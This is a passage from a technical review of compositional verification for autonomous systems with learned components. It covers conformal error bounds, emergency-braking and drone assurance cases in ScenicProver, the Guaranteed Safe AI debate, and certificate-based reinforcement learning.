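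Reachability analysis, as in the ACAS Xu studies, then finds every state that the system could reach if all errors stayed within their bounds. The real system can leave this set only after some error exceeds its bound, which happens in at most a fraction α of runs, so at least 1 − α of runs stay inside. The statistical statement and the proof both concern whole runs, so they can be combined without the gap in the landing study. The result still assumes that the model of motion is exact, and that calibration and deployment use the same controller and the same distribution of starting states. Waite and colleagues leave data from other controllers to future work.

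*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extended the method and tested it on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images. The researchers ran 4,000 simulations of 90 steps each, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing. Keeping these groups separate avoids fitting and checking a contract on the same data.

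| Method | Total width of the reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Verification time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds that vary with time (best result) | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 |
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 |

With seven regions, the sets of reachable states were about 21% narrower than with the best time-based bounds, but verification took five times as long. The tool must follow both cases separately whenever a reachable set overlaps two regions. With only two regions, the method did worse than the time-based bounds. Geng and colleagues also applied it to a model racing car that senses its surroundings with lasers, and again obtained smaller reachable sets.

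The blur, which they present as a realistic shift in conditions, is a shift from the images on which they trained the network. But the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the camera became blurrier after calibration.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

State-dependent bounds help to verify a system before it runs. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses contracts to change what the system does while it runs. For each estimate y, the method approximates the set of all true states that could have produced y (the preimage of y under the contract M). It then passes the riskiest state in that set to the controller in place of the estimate. For example, if the camera-based estimate of the gap to the car ahead is 40 metres and the set runs from 28 to 45, the controller acts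 as if the gap were 28.

They prove that this keeps the system safe under three conditions. The controller must be safe with perfect perception, the set must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The last condition is natural for the gap to the car ahead, since braking that is hard enough for a 28-metre gap is also hard enough for a 45-metre one. It is doubtful for a car's position in its lane, because the risk measure grows towards both edges, and steering left helps a car near the right edge but endangers one near the left. Miao and colleagues tuned the measure by trial and error to meet the condition.

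Tests of the method in a driving simulator covered every combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 scenarios were safe with perfect perception. With camera-based perception, only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened the drives by an average of 2.8%. In the logs of the 12 remaining failures, the true state had fallen outside the computed set. On new test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

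One controller had nine failures, another had three, and the last had none. Miao and colleagues had collected their training data by driving with "a safe controller". A different controller may steer the car into states where perception makes errors that are missing from the data, just as a new controller can invalidate a conformal bound. They did not test this explanation.

### Interfaces around foundation models

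All these contracts concern a few measurable numbers, such as a position or a distance. But designers of drones and cars increasingly use foundation models, large models trained on broad data, which can describe a scene in words or judge whether a site is suitable for landing. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that engineers should place such a model behind an explicit interface and concentrate formal reasoning on the parts beyond the interface, rather than try to prove the whole model correct. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no new experiments.

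Zheng and colleagues argue that safety requirements refer to objects, distances and times, whereas a foundation model works on pixels and internal numbers without stated meanings. They propose converting its output into a symbolic world model, an explicit record of objects, their properties and their relations. The interface would specify what each entry means, including its units, coordinate system, period of validity and uncertainty. For example, a component that detects a pedestrian should also report the evidence, where and when the detection applies, and the conditions under which it is reliable. When those conditions fail, it should report "unknown" instead of guessing. They would write these terms as assume-guarantee contracts, and they cite the bounds of Waite and colleagues as an example of how to state uncertainty in them. They note that such a contract documents what a component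 should do but does not by itself guarantee that the component does it.

Even when every component satisfies its contract, the system can fail if data change meaning between components. Zheng and colleagues cite NeuroSymLand, a drone system that converts neural perception output into probabilistic statements and a structured scene description, then reasons about where to land. An error in that conversion can produce a correctly formatted description that makes all later reasoning wrong. Suppose perception reports a 70% chance that a patch of ground is flat, and the conversion records it as flat. Perception may be perfectly calibrated and the reasoning logically valid, but the drone will ignore the 30% chance that the ground is not flat.

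In the quadcopter experiment, the camera located the pad relative to the quadcopter, the motion-capture system located the quadcopter in the room, and the software combined the two. Sun and colleagues identify the lack of synchronisation between these measurements as the main source of error. Each measurement can be accurate when it is taken, but if the quadcopter is moving at 1 metre per second, a lag of a tenth of a second between them shifts the calculated position of the pad by 10 centimetres, the full width of the target box. Checking each sensor against an accuracy contract would not reveal this error unless the contract also covered timing.

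Zheng and colleagues therefore want engineers to verify each conversion separately by showing that it preserves the identity of objects, their relations in space and time, and the uncertainty attached to them. They apply the same requirement to translations of written rules into formal specifications and of proved properties into runtime monitors. To replace a learned component without reverifying the rest of the system, engineers would have to check its conversions as well as its contract.

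This is feasible for units, coordinates and timestamps, because both sides of the conversion have a precise meaning. The step from an image to "flat ground" is harder, since pixels have no formal meaning for the conversion to preserve. Engineers can only compare the model's descriptions with labelled examples, which is conformance testing again. They could measure the pad's true position in advance for the quadcopter, but for a judgement such as "suitable for landing", somebody first has to decide what the correct answer is.

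## Emergency braking: combining proofs, tests and supplier guarantees

An automatic emergency braking system brakes when it detects that the car is about to hit something. Its parts need different kinds of evidence. Engineers can prove facts about a short control program, but they have to test a camera network, and for a radar they usually rely on the supplier's specification. The earliest compositional study of such a system only looked for crashes. A more recent one uses proofs, tests and specifications together to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the car keeps its distance.

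### Searching for a crash in two halves

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) studies a simulated car that drives towards a stationary one. Falsification means searching for a run that violates a requirement, in this case that the distance between the cars never reaches zero. A radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and a neural network that decides whether a picture contains a car. The moving car starts up to 60 metres away, at up to 40 miles per hour.

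Nobody can search all combinations of speed, distance and picture, so Dreossi and colleagues split the search:

1. Replace the network with a perfect classifier and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a crash.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starts that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one. In this "region of uncertainty", the outcome depends on the network.
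4. Look for pictures from this region that the real network gets wrong. The researchers generated pictures of a car on a desert road from three numbers: its position across the road, its distance and the brightness. They tested 1,000 evenly spread combinations and fitted a simple function to predict where the network fails.
5. Run the complete system, with the real network, on the pictures that it is likely to get wrong. A crash in this run is a real failure of the simulated system.

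AlexNet, an image classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. With a dim picture of a car there, the approaching car crashed when it started at 25 miles per hour and 40 metres away. It also crashed when it started at 27 miles per hour and 45 metres away, but when the researchers moved the other car to the side of the road, AlexNet recognised it and the two cars stayed at least 9 metres apart.

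Some of the network errors were harmless. For example, a second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but at that distance the system uses the radar instead of the camera.

### Why an unsuccessful search proves nothing

If step 5 produces no crash, the system may still be unsafe. The search tries a limited number of pictures of one road and varies only three things in them. One of Inception-v3's errors was a single point surrounded by correct answers, so a slightly different sample would have missed it. The fitted function is also only a guide, since it disagreed with the real network on about 9% of test pictures for AlexNet and 17% for Inception-v3.

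The method may also miss some crashes. Step 3 discards any start that is safe with both artificial classifiers, but a network that is right at some moments and wrong at others might still cause a crash from that start. This may be unlikely for braking, where detecting an obstacle more often normally means braking more, but the method doesn't check for it.

Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot expect this procedure to prove such systems correct. For a proof, they would need a verifier for both simplified systems and a way to cover the whole region of uncertainty instead of sampling it.

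The search can't provide a failure rate either, because it targets pictures likely to cause failures. Estimating a rate requires random samples from a stated distribution of driving conditions.

### The parts of a braking system and their contracts

In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) start from such a distribution. Their tool builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes, such as a highway in random weather with a car of random width ahead. In their example, a manufacturer must convince a regulator that its car keeps a minimum distance in a given share of cases, with a given confidence.

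The car has three distance sensors: a radar, a laser and a camera. A median filter passes on the middle one of their three readings. A controller sets the throttle, and an actuator carries out the command. Most of these components have a contract:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Error of at most 0.1 m | Supplier's specification |
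| Laser | No rain or snow | Error of at most 0.1 m | Supplier's specification |
| Camera | – | None | – |
| Median filter | None | Outputs the middle reading | Proof |
| Speedometer | None | Exact speed | Assumed |
| Controller | None | Full braking when the measured distance is below a danger threshold | Proof |
| Actuator | None | Full braking lowers the speed by 0.9 per time step, or to zero | Assumed to hold in 99% of runs |

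If both suppliers' conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance. The median is then within 0.1 metres too, whatever the camera reports. If the median were too high, at least two readings would be too high, but only the camera's can be. The same argument rules out a median that is too low.

The controller's proof is short because it covers only a safety filter, a few lines of code that override the ordinary throttle program when the car ahead is too close. Otherwise, the throttle program can do anything. The threshold for "too close" includes an extra 0.1 metres to allow for the permitted measurement error.

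Vin and colleagues proved that the component contracts together imply the system-level property that the car never comes within 5 metres of the one ahead. This was the hardest proof, because it involves multiplication and rounding to whole time steps, a kind of arithmetic that no algorithm can decide in general.

The system contract itself assumes that the car starts at rest with enough space in front of it, and that the car ahead never loses more than 0.9 of speed in one step, which is exactly the loss under full braking. If the car ahead hits a wall and stops dead, the second assumption fails and the contract requires nothing. A simulated run in which this happens would therefore satisfy the contract even if the cars collided.

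### Three kinds of evidence

ScenicProver accepts a proof, a set of simulations or an assumption as evidence for a contract. Each gives a lower bound p on the probability that the contract holds in a run, and a confidence c that the bound is correct.

The user writes a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every step. If Lean accepts the proof, p is 1. ScenicProver can translate only simple components into Lean, namely those that use arithmetic and operations such as minimum and maximum but no loops.

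The second option, simulation, works for any component the simulator can run. ScenicProver draws random scenes, simulates them and counts how many runs satisfy the contract. It then applies the Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934 and is exact for outcomes that are either success or failure. If k of n runs succeed, the limit is the value of p at which k or more successes would have a probability of only 1 − c. When every run succeeds, this gives

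pⁿ = 1 − c, so p = (1 − c)^(1/n).

At 99.9% confidence, reaching a limit of 99% takes 688 runs without a failure, and reaching 99.9% takes 6,905. When no run fails, Clopper-Pearson gives a tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality, which Li and colleagues used for the landing aircraft. For 1,752 runs without a failure, Clopper-Pearson gives 99.61% and Hoeffding gives 95.6%.

Finally, the user can simply state p and c. Vin and colleagues set p to 99% and c to 99.9% for the actuator, reasoning that a manufacturer could measure braking separately. They assumed that the radar and laser always meet their specifications under the stated conditions.

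The result is an assurance case, a structured argument that traces the system-level claim back to the evidence for each part. A regulator can see from it which contracts are labeled "Assumed".

### Adding up the failures

Suppose two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂. The first fails in at most 1 − p₁ of runs and the second in at most 1 − p₂. The share of runs in which at least one fails is largest when they never fail together, and it then equals the sum of the two. Both contracts therefore hold with a probability of at least

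1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Each limit is correct only with its own confidence, c₁ or c₂. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both limits are correct with probability at least c₁ × c₂. A proved contract has p = 1 and c = 1, so including it doesn't change the result of either formula.

The loss grows with every component that has only statistical evidence. If each one has a limit of 99% at 99.9% confidence, the results are:

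| Components | Limit for the system | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 50% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 0% | 90.5% |

To guarantee 99% for a system of ten such components, each would need 99.9%, which would take about ten times as many clean runs. Assuming that the components fail independently would hardly help, because 0.99 to the power 10 is still only 90.4%. The limit is very pessimistic only if the components tend to fail in the same runs.

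Vin and colleagues formally assume in their theory that the evidence is independent, but dropping this assumption makes little difference when confidence in each component is high. The same reasoning about sums then gives a confidence of c₁ + c₂ − 1, which for two components at 99.9% is 99.8% instead of 99.8001%.

Both limits must also refer to the same distribution of runs, which is a more demanding condition. In a closed loop, that distribution depends on every component, so strictly speaking, a new controller invalidates the old test results for perception, just as it invalidates conformal bounds. Vin and colleagues, however, present retesting only the changed components as an advantage of composition.

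### Using a proof to save tests

The suppliers' conditions all hold at once in about 35% of the scenes. In the others, the car ahead is narrow or it is raining or snowing, so there is no proof about the measured distance. Vin and colleagues introduced an operation called the weak merge to combine a proof for some scenes with tests for the rest.

Let A₁ be the condition under which the proof applies, let q be the share of scenes that satisfy it, and let p₁ and p₂ be the limits for scenes inside and outside A₁. The merged contract then holds with a probability of at least

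q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂.

The merge is "weak" because the combined contract guarantees only that at least one of the two original guarantees holds. Here both original contracts guarantee the same accuracy, so the combined contract does too.

ScenicProver draws a random scene and checks the weather and the width of the car ahead. If the proof covers the scene, ScenicProver counts a success without running the simulation. Otherwise it runs the simulation. This works because both conditions are fixed before the car starts to move. If a condition could change during a run, ScenicProver would have to simulate the run to find out whether the proof applied.

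Vin and colleagues compared eight hours of testing with and without the merge:

| | Without merge | With merge |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes covered by the proof | 0 | 1,876 |
| Simulated runs with accurate distances | 3,374 | 3,446 |
| Simulated runs with a distance error above 0.1 m | 220 | 197 |
| Overall success rate | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Limit for perception (99.9% confidence) | 92.55% | 95.59% |
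| Limit for the whole system (99.8% confidence) | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row subtracts one percentage point for the actuator, as the rule for sums requires. Vin and colleagues also report that 15 minutes of testing with the merge gave a better limit than eight hours without it.

### How much the merge really gained

These counts are inconsistent. If the proof is correct for the scenes it covers, those scenes should also succeed in simulation. The two success rates should then differ only by chance, and the merge should only make the estimate more precise. Instead, they differ by 2.5 percentage points, more than five standard errors.

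The covered scenes could explain the difference only if about 7.5% of them failed in simulation. The failure rate in the other scenes, where the sensors work less well, was only 5.4%. A difference between the two test runs seems a more likely explanation, but the published output doesn't identify one. If both runs had had the same overall failure rate, the limit without the merge would have been about 94.4%, and the merge would have gained about 0.2 points instead of three.

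Vin and colleagues also aren't quite right to describe the comparison as one between their method and testing the whole system. In the run without the merge, they tested only whether the measured distance was accurate, then combined the result with the same proofs and assumptions as before. A whole-system test would have counted a failure only when the car came within 5 metres of the one ahead. A brief measurement error of 0.2 metres breaks the perception contract but would rarely bring the car that close, so a whole-system test might have produced a higher limit than either run.

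The second case study allows a cleaner comparison. A simulated drone flies along a wall in the wind and has to stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, moving closer whenever it is too far away. It estimates its position by satellite navigation and by tracking features on the ground. The satellite estimates have a guaranteed accuracy when reception is good, and the ground-tracking estimates have one when the wind is light. Another contract specifies how accurately the drone follows commands in moderate wind.

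All these conditions hold in 53% of scenes. For the baseline here, the researchers actually tested the whole drone, simulating 1,752 flights in eight hours. With the merge, they simulated 1,738 flights and counted another 1,980 scenes as successes because of the proof. No flight failed in either case, so the lower limits on the success rate depend only on the totals. They are 99.61% for 1,752 and 99.81% for 3,718. The proof roughly halved the upper limit on the failure rate for the same computing time, but it relied on assumptions about the sensors and the drone's motion that the baseline didn't need.

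### What the simulations leave out

ScenicProver can test a component, including a neural network, without knowing how it works, but neither case study contains a neural network. The braking system's "camera" gets the true distance from the simulator and adds a small amount of Gaussian noise, and the drone's two position estimators work similarly.

The braking result of 94.59% mostly reflects how much of this noise the researchers chose to add. According to Vin and colleagues, the radar fails by reading too high and the laser by reading too low. As long as the camera is accurate, the median of the three readings is accurate too. If only one of the other sensors fails, the median is the reading of the camera or the working sensor. If both fail, the camera's reading lies between theirs and is the median. So if the simulated sensors behave as described, all 417 failures in the two tests must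 have involved camera noise of more than 0.1 metres.

Real networks' errors differ from Gaussian noise. AlexNet missed the car altogether under particular conditions, and would presumably have missed it in the next picture too. To model such errors realistically, engineers would need error sets measured from a real camera, as in the landing studies.

The share of scenes that the proof covers is also a choice. Suppose the same car is sold somewhere rainy, where both suppliers' conditions hold in only 10% of scenes. If the limit for the remaining scenes stays the same, the system's limit falls from 94.6% to about 93.0%. Vin and colleagues state in a footnote that their test results are sound only for the simulated system, and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

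### The dispute over world models

AI safety researchers now debate whether a proof about a model can support a claim about the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Its 17 authors include Seshia, Wing and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. Each guarantee needs a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings), a safety specification and a verifier. In ScenicProver, these are a Scenic program, a system contract, and Lean combined with statistical tests.

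Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are not enough because they assume the future will resemble the test conditions. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, and the estimate would then no longer hold. The researchers therefore want the world model to cover all relevant future effects and, where feasible, to over-approximate them.

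Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this still requires someone to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time examining specific threats directly. He also considers even a network with a few billion parameters far too large to verify. His most extreme example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans. He thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

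*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers two critics, Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson. Dickson's example was the Mars rover Perseverance. Its engineers verified the landing software, but their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. The reply concedes that every guarantee concerns a model and that no model is perfect. It mainly argues that an inexact model can still be correct if it over-approximates the world.

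Martinez Suñe also recommends runtime monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious backup controller when they differ. It could then be enough to prove that, for the next couple of time steps, the backup controller will still be able to bring the system to safety. Dickson had also accused the proposal's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero, and Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can allow a stated probability of harm.

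One critic who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be both feasible and informative. The same critic approved of monitors but thought they were pointless for anyone who really believed in the guarantee. In another comment, a critic asked how anyone could soundly over-approximate human psychology, since the proposal is meant to cover AI systems capable of manipulating people.

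The objection to monitors is weak. This kind of guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, so it makes sense to check the model while relying on the guarantee. But how much a monitor helps depends on the backup. If a car's brakes lose half their force on ice, a monitor can detect that the car is slowing down too gradually, but the car is already braking as hard as it can.

The braking study gives some support to each side on over-approximation. The proof that the component contracts imply a safe distance covers any sensor error of up to 0.1 metres and any behaviour of the car ahead within a stated range of acceleration, so nobody had to predict what the other driver would do. This is the kind of argument the reply describes, and it works because acceleration and distance are measurable quantities with plausible physical limits.

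Vin and colleagues had no such limit for the camera or for the mix of weather and vehicles, so they used a specific probability distribution. That distribution is a guess about the world, which is what Hatfield-Dodds objects to. Over-approximating instead would mean allowing any weather and any camera error, and the proof would fail. Nobody in the exchange suggests which quantity to bound for human psychology.

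### Proofs written by AI

The reply to the critics also predicts that AI will make formal modelling and verification much less work. The two ScenicProver case studies provide a little evidence for this. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, which "took significant time". For the drone, which they added in a later version of the paper, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. They judge the two systems to be similarly complex.

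The researchers already had a finished example and the supporting Lean library when they started on the drone, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The result doesn't depend on trusting Claude Code, because ScenicProver generates the statement to be proved from the contracts, and Lean checks the proof and rejects it if it is mistaken. The result still relies on Lean, the translation of components and contracts into Lean, and the contracts themselves.

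Claude Code's proofs show that the drone stays clear of the wall if its sensors meet their specifications. Making such proofs easier to produce doesn't reduce the work of writing those specifications and measuring whether real sensors meet them.

*FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses language models for both the specifications and the reasoning. It checks large programs, mostly written by coding agents, by giving each function a precondition and a postcondition, as in Hoare logic, but in ordinary English. A language model infers what a function should do from how the rest of the program uses it, because the function's own code may contain the mistake.

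One example is a function in a C compiler that Anthropic produced with Claude Code. The function decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects every word that doesn't begin with one of 16 letters, so it wrongly rejects the keyword "nullptr". A specification based on the function's code repeated the error by listing the 16 letters as a requirement. A specification based on the code that calls the function required it to recognise all C keywords, which exposed the bug.

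FM-Agent then goes through each function one small block of code at a time. A language model predicts what will be true after each block and compares the final result with the postcondition. No program like Lean verifies these steps, and the English conditions have no exact meaning to verify them against. Because the reasoning can be wrong, the tool writes a test for every suspected bug and reports the bug only if the test triggers it. Ding and colleagues found 522 new bugs this way in programs of up to 143,000 lines that the developers had already tested, and needed no more than two days per program.

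That is strong evidence that the tool finds bugs, but it doesn't show that functions without a reported bug are correct. In a preliminary experiment, Claude Code correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases (98.6%). If a longer argument needed 50 such predictions and the errors were independent, all 50 would be right only about half the time. Testing suspected bugs catches false alarms, but no check catches a mistake that makes faulty code look correct, so a report of no bugs from FM-Agent proves no more than a search for crashes that finds none.

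## A navigation task divided among separately trained policies

In most of the cases so far, the learned component already existed, and researchers looked for a contract that it might satisfy. Designers can instead divide a task into parts before any training, state what each part must achieve, and train a separate network for each part until the network achieves it.

A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on what the system observes, and here each policy is a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, adjusting the network so that its actions earn a higher numerical reward.

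Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, using a simulated labyrinth where some rooms contain lava. The system must have at least a 95% probability of getting from the start to the goal without touching lava. A separate policy learns each subtask, such as crossing one room.

### Subtasks with entry and exit conditions

The designer gives each subtask a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. The subtask's contract assumes that the policy starts in an entry state and guarantees that, with probability at least p, it reaches an exit state within the time limit. Subtasks chain together in the same way as the probabilistic Hoare triples in the TaxiNet case.

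A high-level model represents the labyrinth as a graph. Its nodes are the places where one policy can hand over to another, and its edges are the subtasks. Each subtask either succeeds, with probability p, or ends the attempt. The predicted success of a route is therefore the product of the probabilities along it. Three subtasks at 98% each give

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 94.1%,

which misses the 95% target. Each of the three needs the cube root of 0.95, or about 98.3%. The shares need not be equal. If one policy reaches only 97%, the other two can make up for it with 99.0% each, but if one is stuck at 94%, no improvement in the others will help.

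### Why every entry state has to count

Suppose the second policy always succeeds from nine-tenths of its entry states but only 80% of the time from the rest. Its average over evenly sampled entry states is 98%. However, the first policy determines where the second one starts. If the first always finishes close to one wall, and the entry states there are the ones with the lower success rate, the second policy succeeds 80% of the time and the whole route only 76.8%.

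Neary and colleagues therefore require each policy to succeed with probability at least p from every entry state. They prove that if all the policies meet this requirement, the real system completes its task at least as often as the high-level model predicts. The proof takes the subtasks in order. The first policy may leave the system in any mixture of the second policy's entry states, but if the second policy has at least a 98% chance of success from each of those states, it has at least that chance from any mixture of them. Each bound holds whatever happened earlier, so the probabilities can be multiplied without assuming that failures are independent. Multiplying them gives a slightly higher bound than the 94% obtained by adding up the failure rates.

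The requirement also makes it safe to retrain one part. A new policy for the first room may change where the second policy starts, but a bound that covers every entry state remains valid. In the landing and braking cases, by contrast, a new controller could invalidate the perception tests.

### Setting and revising the requirements

Nobody has to choose the probabilities by hand. The high-level model yields an optimisation problem, which is to find the p values with the smallest sum for which some route still reaches the goal with a probability of at least 95%. Subtasks off that route get a requirement of zero, so no training goes into them. The full procedure is a loop:

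1. Solve the optimisation problem to set a requirement for each subtask.
2. Choose the policy that falls furthest short of its requirement and train it for 50,000 steps.
3. Run that policy 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and record how often it succeeds.
4. If it has used up its training budget of 500,000 steps, treat its measured success rate as the most it can achieve.
5. Find the best route given the measured rates. Stop if its predicted success exceeds 95%, and otherwise return to step 1.

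If no set of requirements can reach the target any more, the procedure reports this. The designer must then accept a lower target, allow more training or divide the task further.

In the first version of the labyrinth, the agent moves on a grid and has 1,600 possible combinations of position and direction. Each action has a 10% chance of producing the effect of a different one. The procedure first chose the shortest route, which uses four policies and passes through the lava rooms. If the overall success requirement were split equally, each policy would need a 98.7% chance of success. Once two of the policies had reached nearly 100%, the other two needed only about 97.5%.

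One of these two policies, which had to cross the upper lava room, had a success rate of only 88% when its training budget ran out. This was below its required rate and limited the whole route to a success rate of at most 88%. The procedure then switched to a longer route that avoids the lava and required a success rate of about 99% from each of its five policies. After they had trained, the predicted success rate rose above 95%.

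*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with policies that receive only a small image of their immediate surroundings. This time the policy for the upper lava room reached 94%. The model predicted 91% for the whole route, and the procedure again switched to the longer one.

### Comparison with a single policy

The researchers also used the same learning algorithm to train a single policy for the entire task. They tested both approaches on a second version of the labyrinth, where the task was to roll a ball to the goal in a physics simulator.

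| Labyrinth | Separate policies | One policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Under 2 million training steps | About 30 million |
| Rolling ball | 450,000 | Target not met after more than 13 million |

Neary and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not a fair comparison", because only the separate policies were given the entry and exit conditions. The step counts for the grid also leave out the test runs. Some of the gain probably comes from more frequent rewards. On the grid, a policy for one room receives a reward at the room's exit, whereas a single policy may have to cross several rooms by chance before receiving one. The results show that a good decomposition can greatly reduce the training needed, but they don't show that finding one would take little effort.

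Trained policies can also be reused. In the 2023 study, the researchers built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and solved them in order. The first required three policies and 150,000 training steps. The second reused two of these and needed one new policy. In the fourth, every policy on the chosen route came from an earlier labyrinth, so the procedure predicted that the system would meet its target before it had taken a step there. This prediction depends on the rooms behaving exactly as they did before.

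### Whether 300 test runs are enough

The theorem requires a lower bound on each policy's success from its worst entry state. In their experiments, Neary and colleagues instead measured average success over random entry states, which the example with the bad wall shows is insufficient. They acknowledge that their method gives only "rough estimates" of the bound, particularly for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many entry states.

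Even for the average, 300 runs are only just enough. The table shows how many runs without a single failure each policy would need to establish its share of a 95% target, at 95% confidence per policy:

| Subtasks in sequence | Requirement for each | Clean runs for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 59 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 176 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 293 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 585 |

On the five-policy route, a policy that failed once in 300 runs would miss this standard. Even if all five had perfect records, the chance that all five limits are correct would be about 77%. Neary and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality for calculating a confidence range, but after 300 clean runs it guarantees a success rate of only 92.9%.

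The stopping rule biases the final prediction somewhat upward, because the procedure tests the policies repeatedly during training and stops the first time the prediction passes 95%. A lucky set of runs can therefore end training too early.

Testing the whole system gives better evidence in this case. The task always begins in the same state, so there is no worst entry state to consider, and 59 runs without a failure would establish a success probability of at least 95% with 95% confidence. The researchers measured the complete system's success during training, and it closely matched the model's predictions. Their claim is therefore credible for the labyrinths they tested, but it rests on measurement. They could have proved it for the grid, because a fixed policy on 1,600 states with known slip probabilities forms a finite random process. A program such as PRISM, which the TaxiNet studies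 used, could calculate the policy's probability of success from every entry state.

### A certificate for each policy

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, replace the test runs with proofs. Their tasks also consist of subtasks in which the system has to reach a target region while avoiding unsafe ones. Alongside each policy, they train a second network, V, which assigns a number to every state. V is a certificate if it meets four conditions for some number λ greater than 1:

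- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state.
- Wherever V is at most λ and the system has not reached the target, the next step lowers V by at least some fixed amount on average.

V works like a measure of danger. To reach an unsafe state, it would have to climb from 1 to λ while tending to fall. A non-negative quantity that never rises on average can do this with a probability of at most 1/λ. It can't hover in between forever either, because it keeps falling by a fixed amount on average. The system therefore reaches the target safely with a probability of at least

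1 − 1/λ.

For 95%, λ must be 20.

A robot on a row of squares numbered 0 to 6 makes a small example. The target is square 0, a pit is on square 6, and the robot starts on square 1. Each step takes it one square towards the target with a probability of 80%, and one square towards the pit otherwise. Let V be 1 on square 1 and double with each square towards the pit, so that it is 32 at the pit. From any square in between, V halves with a probability of 0.8 and doubles with a probability of 0.2, so its average after one step is

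0.8 × V/2 + 0.2 × 2V = 0.8V.

V meets all four conditions, so the robot reaches the target with a probability of at least 1 − 1/32, or 96.9%. The exact probability is 99.93%, which shows that a certificate's bound can be valid without being close. If V tripled with each square instead of doubling, it would still fall on average, and the bound would be 99.6%.

Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, which uses the fact that danger is usually several steps away. The robot needs at least five steps to reach the pit, and V shrinks by a fifth on average in each step. The failure bound of 1/32 can therefore be multiplied by 0.8⁵, which raises the guarantee from 96.9% to 99.0%. Small improvements like this matter when the guarantee for a route is the product of many bounds.

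### How the certificate is checked

A trained network may violate the conditions somewhere, so a separate verifier checks them over the whole region. For the starting and unsafe regions, it divides the space into small cells and uses intervals to bound the network's output on each one, as in the block-by-block proofs. For the falling condition, it checks the points of a grid. The two networks and the system's motion can change only by a limited amount between neighbouring points, so if V falls by more than a calculated margin at each relevant grid point, it must also fall at all the states in between. When the verifier finds a violation, it adds that state to the training data, and both the policy and V are retrained.

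This proof covers every entry state, because V must be at most 1 throughout the starting region. It also covers runs of any length, which testing can't do, since no finite run shows that a system will never reach its target. Neary and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each subtask a time limit. The proof requires an equation for the system's motion and the exact distribution of the random disturbances, whereas testing requires only a simulator.

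The grid limits the method to systems with few state variables. If the verifier needs 300 points along each axis, a position on a flat floor would require 90,000 points. The rolling ball, with two position and two velocity coordinates, would require 8.1 billion. The simulated aircraft in the landing study, with six variables, would require more than 700 trillion.

Žikelić and colleagues report one experiment, which has two variables. A point moves through a square of nine rooms, with random noise at every step, and must reach the opposite corner without touching a wall. A single policy trained for the whole task occasionally hit a wall, and the method could not verify any guarantee for it. The researchers then made the centre of each room a possible intermediate goal and allowed four hours for each subtask. The method verified nine subtasks, with proved success probabilities between 57.7%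 and 75.1%. The best route used three of them, at 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gave a guaranteed success probability of 33.0% for the whole task.

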